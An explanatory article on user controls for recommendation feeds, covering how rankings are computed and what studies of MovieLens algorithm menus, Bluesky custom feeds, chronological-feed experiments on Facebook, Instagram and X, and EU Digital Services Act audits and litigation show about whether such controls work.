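# Switches, sliders and filters for recommendation feeds: what user controls do when tested

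## How a feed is built and where a user can intervene

A recommendation feed is a stream of items, such as posts, videos, songs or news articles, that an online service selects and orders for each user. The software that does this is called a recommender system, or recommender. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix and Spotify all have one. Most recommenders rely on profiling, the use of data about a person's behaviour or traits to predict what that person will want. A feed control is any part of the interface that lets a user deliberately change what the feed shows or how it plays. Examples include the switch between a personalised and a chronological feed, the list of muted words, the "Not interested" button and the autoplay setting. A setting's default is the option that applies until the user changes it.

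Two controls next to each other on a settings page can act on quite different parts of the recommender, so this section describes those parts first.

### From a pool of items to a feed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides building a feed into four stages. The service removes items that break its moderation rules, picks candidates from what remains, gives each candidate a numeric score, and adjusts the order for secondary reasons such as variety. After these stages, it presents or plays the items.

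Gathering candidates has to be quick and rough because the pool can contain billions of items. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a few hundred remain after this step. The social network X draws its candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from other accounts' posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before.

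Each candidate then receives a ranking score, the number by which the recommender sorts the feed. The score usually rests on engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments, viewing time and the like. A company may care more about revenue, or about people coming back next month, but it cannot measure what one video on one afternoon contributes to either. It learns at once whether the user clicked. So a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, and a formula adds up the predictions. X (2026) gives the formula in the notes to its published code:

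ranking score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

A weight is a number that sets how much one property of an item counts. On X, the predicted actions include liking, replying, sharing, pressing "not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

Suppose a video service has six candidate videos for a user named Mira, who follows a football channel and a friend. The service gives a weight of 1 to finishing a video, 2 to liking it and −4 to pressing "Not interested".

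| Video | Account followed? | Age | Chance she finishes | Chance she likes | Chance she presses "Not interested" | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match highlights | Yes (football channel) | 20 hours | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Friend's holiday | Yes (friend) | 1 hour | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Transfer rumours | Yes (football channel) | 3 hours | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
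| Sourdough lesson | No | 2 days | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Ten-day diet | No | 5 hours | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Election debate | No | 8 hours | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The highlights, for instance, score 0.70 + 2 × 0.20 − 4 × 0.02 = 1.02. Sorting by score would put two videos from the football channel in the top three. Many services avoid this by re-ranking, or changing the order of items that the recommender has already scored. If Mira's service cuts the score of a channel's second video by a fifth, the transfer rumours fall to 0.66, below the sourdough lesson. Her feed then shows the highlights, holiday, sourdough, rumours, diet and debate, in that order.

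Filtering can happen at different points in the sequence. X removes posts from blocked accounts and posts with muted keywords before scoring, then checks the selected posts for spam, violence and deleted material.

The service can make further choices when it presents recommendations. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, collected videos from four places: the homepage grid, the search results, the sidebar, and the autoplay video that loads when another ends. The autoplay video is therefore not necessarily the next one on the homepage.

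Some newer systems blur these stages. In a generative recommender, a language model produces a code for the item the user is likely to choose next. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which such a model supplies a hundred to more than a thousand candidates to a separate ranker. OneRec, built by the Chinese video company Kuaishou, can replace the whole sequence, though Kuaishou has also run it with a second model that selects among 512 candidates. When one model produces the finished list, there is no separate weighted sum for a slider to alter, so a control would have to change the model's input or filter its output.

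### What the recommender learns from

The probabilities in Mira's table come largely from data about other people. Collaborative filtering finds users whose past behaviour resembles hers and recommends what they went on to choose. Amazon's early version amounted to "customers who bought this also bought that". The technique works without information about an item's content. If people who watch football also tend to finish diet videos, a diet video will score well for Mira even though she has never looked for one.

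The other half of the comparison is her own behaviour, which reaches the recommender as explicit and implicit signals. An explicit signal is an action taken to tell the recommender something, such as pressing "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the recommender infers a preference, such as watching to the end. Implicit signals accumulate much faster. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, on videos averaging 20 seconds, and skips half of them, leaves a record on over half a million videos. A few button presses add little to that record unless the service gives them extra weight.

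Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024) count a like as explicit feedback in *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, but Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) count it as implicit in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*. Both classifications are reasonable, since a like is also a message to whoever posted the item. Li and colleagues add a category, intentional implicit feedback, for ordinary behaviour that people use as a hint, such as skipping a video they would normally enjoy so that the feed will offer something else. The difficulty for the user is that this skip may look the same in the data as one made out of boredom.

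### Which step each control changes

Each row below applies one control to Mira's original feed.

| Control | Step it changes | Mira's feed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a feed of followed accounts, newest first | Gathering and scoring | Holiday, rumours, highlights |
| Switching personalisation off | Scoring, and possibly gathering | An order that ignores her history, such as most-watched first |
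| Slider that raises the weight on likes from 2 to 4 | Scoring | Holiday, highlights, sourdough, rumours, debate, diet |
| Topic control that adds 0.2 to cooking videos | Scoring | Highlights, sourdough, holiday, rumours, diet, debate |
| Rule filter that excludes the word "diet" | Filtering | Highlights, holiday, sourdough, rumours, debate |
| "Not interested" on the diet video | Scoring of later feeds | The diet video goes now; similar ones score lower next time |
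| Written request for "less football, more cooking" | Whichever step the service translates it into | Depends on the translation |
| Autoplay off | Playing | Same order, but nothing starts when the highlights end |

The effect of the topic control depends heavily on when it acts. It moves the sourdough lesson from third place to second, but however far Mira turns it up, it can't add a second cooking video, because her six candidates include only one. To add another, the control would also have to affect the gathering step.

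Weights and filters also differ in that other signals can override a weight. *Pilot*, by Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, describes a tool for building feeds on the social network Bluesky, in which a user who assigns +2 to posts mentioning a subject moves them up without removing anything else. A negative weight on "diet" would move diet videos down, but one with strong enough predictions would still get through. A rule filter includes or excludes every item that meets a condition, so a filter against diet videos would remove them all. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which sets out a system for turning interviews into feeds, keeps weights and filters separate because when a single instruction to a language model covered both, posts that the user always wanted excluded could still earn high ratings for their other qualities.

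"Not interested" behaves more like a weight, though it looks like a filter. On X, a muted keyword removes a post before scoring, whereas "not interested" is one of the actions the model predicts. If Mira presses the button, the predicted chance that she rejects the next diet video might rise from 0.05 to 0.30, which would lower its score from 0.50 to −0.50. The size of the change and how widely it spreads to similar videos depend on the model.

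Researchers usually sort controls into three groups. *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) defines input controls as those that change the user's profile, process controls as those that choose the algorithm or adjust its parameters, and output controls as those that let the user sort the finished recommendations or give feedback on them. For *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (2019), Harambam and Makhortykh built a prototype news site with a panel for each group and showed it to Dutch news readers. In Mira's case, a saved list of favourite topics is an input control, the slider for likes is a process control, and a button that re-sorts the six videos by date is an output control. Switching personalisation off stops the feed from using her profile.

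The grouping is useful, but some controls don't fit neatly into one category. A topic slider is an input control if it edits the profile and an output control if it only rearranges the list, and the user may see the same slider in both cases. Ain and colleagues classify feedback on a recommendation as output, though much of its effect comes later, through the profile. An alternative framework, *Interactive Recommending*, has four parts (input data, the model of the user, the model of the outside context, and presentation). Autoplay, which doesn't change the list, fits more naturally under presentation.

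### Three questions and how to answer them

There are three separate questions about any control: whether it changes the feed, whether people use it, and whether they are better off. For example, people may leave a filter that works perfectly unopened in a menu, or often press a button that does very little.

A control's label is poor evidence of what the control does, since some controls are placebos that appear to work but do not do what they promise. *Behind the Feed* (2026) catalogued 210 notices, explanations and controls on six social platforms, but an inventory like this cannot show whether the wording matches how the system behaves. Published code is only a partial check. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X put the code for its main feed on GitHub on 20 January 2026. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the release did not appear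 to include the weights. Without them, an outsider can see that a signal enters the score but not whether it matters.

Outsiders therefore run sock-puppet audits. A sock-puppet account is one that researchers operate, usually by software, to see how a service responds to chosen actions. To test a button, they can give two accounts the same viewing history, press the button on only one, and compare the feeds that follow. They need the second account because feeds change even without the button press. For *Empire Amplifier*, a program used a Firefox browser to search YouTube, watch videos and record every recommendation. The researchers used each puppet only once so that no history carried over. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has a language model choose the puppets' actions, with personas drawn from survey data.

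However, a puppet imitates a person only roughly. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, lists its compromises: each simulated teenager had a single interest, the accounts were new, and the main data collection covered four topics, one location and ten days. A control that works on a week-old account might have less effect on one with years of history. Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier work after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Puppet audits also cannot measure uptake, the share of people offered a control who use it, because a puppet presses the button when programmed to.

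Uptake can be measured from a service's usage logs, which record who changed which setting. If a million people have a switch and 20,000 use it, uptake is 2%. The logs cannot show whether the other 980,000 disliked the idea or never found the switch, or what the switch did for those who used it. People who look for a way to limit their feed were probably already unhappy with it, so comparing them with everyone else mixes the effect of the control with their reasons for wanting it. Observational studies of feeds generally have this problem, so *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes what Twitter users experienced without making a strict causal claim about the algorithm's effects beyond users' own preferences.

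A randomised experiment deals with the mixing by letting chance decide who gets the control. The effect it measures depends on whether researchers offer the control or tell people to use it. Suppose one person in ten would use a new switch if offered it, and it would save each of them 20 minutes a day. If the offer has no effect on anyone else, the group that received it will average only 2 minutes a day less than the comparison group. If researchers instead tell everyone to flip the switch, they might find an effect nearer 20 minutes, but they won't learn how many people would choose to use it, and people who are told to flip a switch may respond differently from those who choose to. Researchers in small studies often give such instructions too. In the first *Pilot* study, Goyal and colleagues walked participants through the controls and later asked them to try any they had not touched.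 This is a sensible way to learn what a tool can do, but it doesn't show how many people would open it at home.

Even a good experiment measures only some outcomes over a limited number of weeks. It also cannot easily show what would happen if everyone had the user control, because video makers adapt to whatever the feed promotes but have no reason to adapt to a few thousand volunteers.

Whether people are better off is the hardest of the three to measure, since time spent, satisfaction and regret can move in different directions. Researchers can at least ask people in surveys. Ain and colleagues gave 184 people versions of a course recommender with different controls and had them rate their sense of control, trust, satisfaction, the system's transparency and the quality of its recommendations. Such answers record perceptions, so a report of feeling in control does not show that the feed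 changed. People may also misremember which settings they use.

Interviews and focus groups can reveal what a survey's fixed questions miss, such as why someone ignores a button or what they believe a like does. They involve too few people to estimate how common any answer is. Participants may also end up guessing how they would behave in the future. Harambam and Makhortykh, who had 21 news readers discuss a demonstration on a big screen, acknowledge that talking about controls differs from using them.

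## Choosing which algorithm ranks the feed

The simplest process control is a menu of recommenders. The user picks one, and the service uses it instead of the default to score items. The user doesn't have to set weights or write rules, but does have to judge which recommender is better, often from a name and a short description.

### Switching recommenders on MovieLens

In November 2014 MovieLens, a non-commercial site that predicts how its users will rate films, added a menu that let users choose among four recommenders. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) tracked how people used it until the end of March 2015. They gave the recommenders code names from role-playing games so that users could remember them without learning how they worked.

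| Code name | Description in the menu | How it predicts a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Peasant | Non-personalised | Takes the film's average rating and adjusts it for how generously the user rates |
| Bard | Based on points given to groups of films | Infers ratings from the groups the user favours, then works like the Warrior |
| Warrior | Based on ratings | Looks at how the user rated up to 20 films with similar rating patterns |
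| Wizard | Based on ratings | Describes each film and each user by 50 numbers learned from past ratings, and compares them |

The site randomly assigned each returning user the Peasant, the Warrior or the Wizard and showed them a brief notice about the menu. Nobody started with the Bard, a recommender for new users, though anyone could choose it. When a user switched recommenders, the page immediately reloaded with a new list. The chosen recommender also supplied the predicted ratings on the screen and influenced the search results. Each recommender's predictions made up 90% of the ranking score, and the film's recent popularity made up the other 10%.

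Of the 3,005 users in the study, 748 (24.9%) changed recommender at least once. The logs contain 11,423 changes, but one person made 7,296 of them, so the median of three changes per switcher better reflects typical use. Three changes are enough to try the alternatives and return to a favourite. The median switcher made the first change within ten minutes and the last within 18 hours, usually looking at only one page between changes.

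An uptake of 25% is probably higher than most services could expect, because these were committed users, with a median account age of four and a half years, and the site had just told them about the menu. On the other hand, some people who never switched hardly came back after their first visit, so they had little chance to experiment.

Of the 748 switchers, 539 (72.1%) settled on a different recommender from the one they were assigned. People who started with the Peasant were the most likely to try another, followed by those who started with the Warrior and then the Wizard. Based on the published percentages, about 300 of the switchers started with the Peasant, 250 with the Warrior and 200 with the Wizard. Among switchers, the starting recommender made no detectable difference to the final choice. The Wizard was the most common final choice, followed by the Warrior, with the Bard and the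 Peasant well behind.

The default still largely determined which recommender people ended up with. Although the top bar of every page had a menu for switching, 82% of the 3,005 users finished with the recommender they had been randomly assigned, and only 539 finished with a different one.

The preference for personalised recommendations is hard to interpret because the menu labelled one option as non-personalised. Users had to open the menu to see this, and the logs do not record who opened it without changing anything. Some Peasant users may have looked for an alternative because their recommendations were poor, while others may have opened the menu out of curiosity, read the label and switched on principle. The final choices are ambiguous too, since people may have liked the personalised lists or only the idea of personalisation. The Warrior and the Wizard make a cleaner comparison because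 they had the same description.

Ekstrand and colleagues also examined whether the site could have chosen an algorithm for each user. They hid the five most recent of each person's earlier ratings, reran the Peasant, the Warrior and the Wizard on the rest, and compared the resulting lists of 24 films. The lists were quite different, with an average of 53.8 distinct films across the three out of a possible 72. The Wizard predicted ratings most accurately and recommended the least popular films. The Warrior's lists were slightly more varied and more often included a film whose rating was hidden. None of these measurements predicted a person's final choice better than knowing that most people liked the Wizard, and neither did the age of the account, the number of ratings or the variety of films the person had rated.

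People may have tastes in recommenders that the usual quality measures miss, in which case a service would have to ask them. The choices may also have been partly arbitrary, since people typically made them after glancing at a page or two, though the overall preference for the Wizard suggests they weren't purely random. In an earlier study by the same research group, people who compared single lists of ten films had no measurable preference between the Warrior's method and the Wizard's, so people may need to use the recommenders for a while to notice the difference.

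The study provides less evidence on whether the menu left people better off. Among users with at least a month of data, 83.4% of switchers signed in again a week or more later, compared with 54.5% of those who never switched. But people who visit often have more reason to adjust a site, and the researchers do not attribute the difference to the menu. Among people who never switched, the assigned recommender had no effect on whether they returned.

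*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026), a newer test, has a similar limitation. For 53 days, 22 people used a film recommender that let them switch between a personalised ranking and one that drew 60% of its list from a wider range of genres. They clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of the more varied ones. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation when they have the choice, but the evidence is weak. If the 1,867 recommendations they collected were split evenly between the two rankings, a gap of 3.3 percentage points could easily arise by chance. Click rates also do not show which ranking people chose to keep. The participants changed their settings 248 times, about 11 times each, but this total includes changes to the display and the explanations.

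### What news readers made of the options

Some MovieLens users asked on the site's forums how the Wizard differed from the Warrior. The researchers had withheld this for the sake of the experiment. In February 2019, Harambam and Makhortykh instead explained every control on their prototype news site to four focus groups and asked what people thought. The 21 participants, aged 20 to 65, came from a Dutch publisher's reader panel and a university's student panel. The dummy site had placeholder text for articles, but each article had a topic and a count of how many similar and dissimilar readers had opened it. Changing a setting changed the list of nine recommendations.

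The panel for choosing an algorithm had six options. Three had technical names: collaborative filtering, content-based (which recommends articles resembling those the user has read) and random. The others were characters:

- The "Explorer" put first the articles that people unlike the user had read most.
- The "Diplomat" alternated between articles popular with similar readers and articles popular with dissimilar ones.
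- The "Wizard" promised surprising news and put the articles in random order.

Participants were enthusiastic about this panel. They liked being able to change a whole list of articles with one click, and many saw the characters as a way to get beyond their usual reading. Others found the characters vague and preferred the technical names, which they felt they understood. In an argument about collaborative filtering, one participant said it was dangerous to let people select news from their own circles, and another replied that choosing a bubble was better than being pushed into one without knowing it.

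The explanations also made participants wonder what made another reader "similar" and how the Diplomat could know their political views. One said it still felt as though someone else was deciding what counted as broad news. Another, who was interested in politics, hoped the Wizard would turn up an excellent review of a political film. The Wizard's order was random, so it could not select for that interest, and the menu already had an option labelled "random". At least some of the Wizard's appeal therefore came from its name. The same may be true on MovieLens, where the favourite recommender was also called the Wizard.

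The input panel showed how much of a person's reading had been about politics, sport and entertainment, and had sliders and on/off switches for changing the mix. People valued the overview of their own reading at least as much as the sliders. One liked seeing their actual behaviour next to an ambition such as reading more about art, and another wanted to check every few months whether their interests had shifted. But it was unclear how the sliders affected the reading history, such as whether the site would still use a long record of reading about politics after someone turned politics all the way down. Some suggested that the sliders should start at positions based on the history. Participants also found three topics too crude, though one warned that too many sliders would make people give up.

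Participants liked the output panel least. Its sliders rearranged the finished list by topic or by type of reader, and people struggled to tell them apart from the sliders on the input panel. Several said the output sliders gave them no real control, since the site had already picked the articles. The panel's defenders saw it as a convenience for someone who only wanted to read about politics at that moment and had a long enough list to sort.

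A few participants distrusted the whole idea. One said the controls would give only "an illusion of transparency and control" while the company kept collecting personal data and selling advertising. Better sliders would not answer this objection, which is about the company's motives. Others were more trusting and expected a good company to help its customers, who could otherwise leave.

People who liked a control did not always plan to use it. Some said they would choose an algorithm when they sat down with the news on a Saturday, but not on a weekday. One person would use controls placed beside the recommendations but thought opening a menu each time was "one click too far".

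### Letting anyone add a feed

The people running MovieLens and the Dutch prototype decided which algorithms users could choose from, whereas Bluesky lets anyone add one. Bluesky introduced custom feeds in May 2023 (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2024, *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*). Someone outside the company designs each custom feed, which usually runs on a server that Bluesky does not own. Users can pin custom feeds beside Bluesky's own feeds and swipe between them.

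AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, a guide to the open technical standard on which Bluesky runs, describes how such a feed reaches the screen:

1. The user opens the feed, and the app asks Bluesky for it.
2. Bluesky looks up the server that runs the feed and sends it a request with a signed token that identifies the user.
3. That server returns an ordered list of post addresses, without the posts themselves.
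4. Bluesky fills in the text, authors and like counts, and sends the result to the app.

The feed's server can return any list of posts, either the same for everyone or different for each user. The Bluesky app can still hide posts on that list, and one popular feed has a page where its users can see which posts the app has hidden.

A custom feed can draw on every public post on the network, so its creator chooses which posts to consider as well as how to score them. Unlike Mira's topic control, a cooking feed can search the whole network for cooking posts.

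The simplest feeds need very little code. AT Protocol's *Write a Custom Feed* shows programmers how to build one called "goblin-mode", which searches new posts for words such as "goblin", "wizard" and "chaos" and lists the latest matches first. For You, a far more complex feed, again uses collaborative filtering. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. Its creator, known as Spacecowboy, runs it on a gaming PC in a living room. In *serving the for you feed* (2026), Spacecowboy reports that electricity, a small rented server and two domain names cost about $30 a month.

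Most custom feeds show posts newest first. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed creators and collected data on 88,302 feeds, of which only 15.1% used an order other than chronological. All but one of the creators relied on keywords, and three of them also used lists of approved accounts. Someone who picks a custom feed is therefore usually choosing a subject rather than a ranking method. Unlike Pilot users, who set up their own rules, they use rules that someone else has written.

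The user also has to trust the feed's creator. One creator demonstrated the risk to Zhou and colleagues by turning a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that a creator could sell a popular feed without its users knowing. Most feeds do not publish their rules, so people can judge them only by the description and the posts that appear. Publishing the rules would help users check a feed, but it would also show spammers which keywords to use.

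Many feeds also depend on the same few services. Of the 24 creators, 21 used a ready-made tool to build or host their feeds. One such tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. In March 2026, its developer wrote that the service was struggling with its costs.

### How many feeds there are and who uses them

The number of custom feeds on Bluesky has grown quickly. Quelle and Bovet (2024) counted 39,639 feeds by 18,352 users. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues found more than twice as many feeds, by 41,955 creators. They used likes to estimate each feed's following, because Bluesky does not reveal who has pinned or opened a feed.

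| Likes | Number of feeds | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | 44.4% |
| 1–10 | 37,801 | 42.8% |
| 11–100 | 9,908 | 11.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 1,239 | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.1% |

Even among feeds with at least one like, the median was 3 likes. The most popular feed had 50,757, about one in every 26 likes given to custom feeds. Nearly a quarter of the feeds contained no posts.

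Likes are only a rough guide to how many people use a feed, since people can like a feed and forget it, or open it every day without liking it. In November 2026, For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky* reported that the feed had just over 50,000 likes. But about 72,000 people were already loading it each day when Spacecowboy described it in the spring.

For You's share of Bluesky's daily users depends on how those users are counted. Spacecowboy estimates that about a million people like at least one post on a given day, and For You's daily users would equal 7% of that number. This overstates uptake, because many people read without liking anything. The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb of about 3 million daily users of the mobile app in July, which would make the share a little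 over 2%. Both figures are for a single feed, and nobody outside Bluesky can tell how many people use at least one such feed.

MySky, the other large feed with published figures, lets users adjust its ranking. AT Protocol's *MySky* reported more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026. Some of them may also use For You, so the two figures can't be added to get a total. Both feeds are personalised, although personalised feeds are much harder to build than keyword feeds. As on MovieLens, many of the people who switch algorithms choose another personalised ranking.

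Smaller feeds can also keep regular users. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a Bluesky feed they launched in March 2025 that collects posts about academic papers from the accounts a user follows. It averaged 1,029 users a day over its first six months. The feed displayed a notice about the research during each user's first five visits. Of the people who continued past those visits, about half mostly stopped using the feed after the first week, while the rest used it almost as much after 16 weeks as in the second week. People also interacted with more posts about research after they adopted the feed. This suggests the choice changed what they read, though some may have started using the feed because they were already becoming more interested in research on Bluesky.

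The creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed blame the concentration partly on how hard feeds are to find. Seven said Bluesky should do more to help, and one of them said new users have no idea custom feeds exist. Another complained that the app's list of popular feeds had not changed in two years, and that the feeds on it were all in English and often about the United States. One creator had sent thousands of messages to recruit people. Greenwood and Garg likewise attribute almost all of their growth to word of mouth. Zhou and colleagues did not interview the people who read the feeds, so this explanation comes only from people with feeds to promote.

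Quality may be another reason, because Discover, Bluesky's own personalised feed, can learn from clicks and views, whereas custom feeds long had to rely on public actions such as likes. Bluesky has recently begun to send feed creators detailed data on how people use their feeds. One creator welcomed this as the first chance to do "real recommendation work". A developer of feed-building tools would rather nobody collected the data, because trying a new feed would then give one more party a record of what a person does.

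## Switching personalised ranking off

Some services also let people switch off personalised ranking altogether. Facebook, Instagram and X have offered a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows.

### Chronological and non-profiled feeds

A chronological feed is sorted by date. A non-profiled feed is put together without profiling. A feed can be either without being the other. If Mira's video service showed everyone the country's most-watched videos, her feed would be non-profiled but not chronological. If the service used her viewing history to pick the six videos and then sorted them by date, her feed would be chronological but still profiled. She would see the holiday, rumours, diet, debate, highlights and sourdough, in that order.

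A feed of followed accounts, newest first, normally counts as both. It differs from person to person only because people follow different accounts, and the service doesn't have to predict anything. But its earlier recommendations may have led a user to some of those accounts, so the algorithm may still influence what the feed shows.

Moving to such a feed usually changes both which posts appear and their order, so experiments that compare the two feeds measure the combined effect. They provide little evidence about other non-profiled feeds, such as a list of popular videos.

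### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The first large experiment took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds instead of the default algorithms and studied them for three months.

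Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences.

Compared with the algorithmic feed, the chronological feed had a mixed effect on content quality. Untrustworthy content may have risen because sorting by date does not demote dubious sources, as a ranking algorithm can.

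The chronological feed had no significant effect on how far apart people were on the issues, how they felt about the other side, or how much they knew about politics. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years on the algorithmic feed. The participants' friends also kept posting for an audience that mostly still had the algorithmic feed.

### X in 2023

A later experiment on X tested switching in both directions. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab, the default, and a chronological "Following" tab. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, without X's involvement. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

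The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among the smaller number who installed a browser extension that recorded the setting, the figure was 89%.

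The extension also saved the first 100 posts each person would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 11% of the algorithmic posts and 27% of the chronological ones. Entertainment accounts and political activists had larger shares of the algorithmic feed. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both.

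Political posts as a whole were slightly more common in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological feed (50% against 47%). On Facebook and Instagram, they were more common in the chronological feed. Someone who turns off personalised ranking to avoid politics might therefore see slightly less of it on X but more on Facebook and Instagram.

The table gives results for people who started on each feed. The figures for followed accounts come from the 2,387 participants whose follow lists the researchers could collect.

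| At the end of the experiment | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, moved to algorithmic | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
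| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on had effects that turning it off did not reverse. On a scale combining all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological one. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in their views. Their engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, whereas switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14.

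Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty, hostility towards the other party or well-being. Well-being was the experiment's closest measure of whether people were better off.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises from the accounts people follow. Participants who moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and switching back to the chronological feed doesn't undo those follows. The researchers looked at what these participants' chronological feeds would contain after the experiment, and found that conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts than in the feeds of people who had used the chronological feed throughout. To undo the algorithm's influence, a user would have to review the accounts they follow as well as switch feeds.

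This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again, so the two effects were measured in different people. Those who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were more likely to have a college education and to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. A shortage of participants is unlikely to explain the asymmetry, because 3,759 people began on the algorithmic feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one.

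The conservative direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and a company can change what its algorithm promotes at any time.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. If a platform has several ranking options, it must let users select one and change it at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the interface where the ranking takes place.

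Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommenders, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. A chronological feed is one way to comply, but the law does not require one, nor does it require the non-profiled option to be the default.

The largest services must also have outside auditors check their compliance every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first audit reports on four social media services, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The auditors used quite different methods to examine the same question.

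| Service | Auditor | What the auditor reported about the ranking options |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and found that the choice influenced the recommender's main parameters |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Found that users could select and change an option at any time, and that the control was directly and easily accessible |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence to determine whether the options altered the recommendations properly throughout the period |

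The YouTube check is a better test of whether the control works, because someone looked at the recommendations. But the report does not include how much they changed, and recommendations can change while profiling continues. If a service ignored Mira's viewing history but still used her likes, her feed would look different and still be profiled. The Meta check is even weaker evidence, because a control that does nothing could pass it.

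Researchers could run a stricter test with sock-puppet accounts. They could give two accounts in the same place very different viewing histories, follow the same channels on both, and switch both to the non-profiled option. If the two feeds still differed more than those of two accounts with matching histories, the service would probably still be using the histories. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users in this general way, though their worked example concerns advertising to minors.

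They also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while the other services passed despite similar difficulties. The audit results may therefore partly reflect how cautious the auditors were. Confidential annexes to the reports could describe more thorough tests, but the public can't check them.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

An audit that only checks whether an option exists can miss what happens after someone selects it. In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over how hard the non-profiled feeds on Instagram and Facebook were to find and to keep on. Instagram put the option behind the app's logo and Facebook put it in a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that both services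 returned users to the profiled feed when they started a new session or moved between sections of the app. Bits of Freedom also complained that the non-profiled version lacked essential functions.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It reasoned that users who move to another section of an app have not decided to bring back profiling. It found that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue" and conflicts with Article 27 and with Article 25, which prohibits manipulative design. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports that the court called the automatic return to profiled feeds a prohibited "dark pattern" (manipulative design).

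The court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice in place when they move between sections or close the app. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach from the home page of Instagram's Android app, the Facebook home page, and Reels, the short-video section, on both services. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not comply.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the audits that described Meta's control as directly and easily accessible. The audits covered a period that ended more than a year before the ruling, so the interface could have changed in between. Still, an auditor could have checked within a minute whether the setting persisted, by selecting the chronological feed, closing the app and reopening it.

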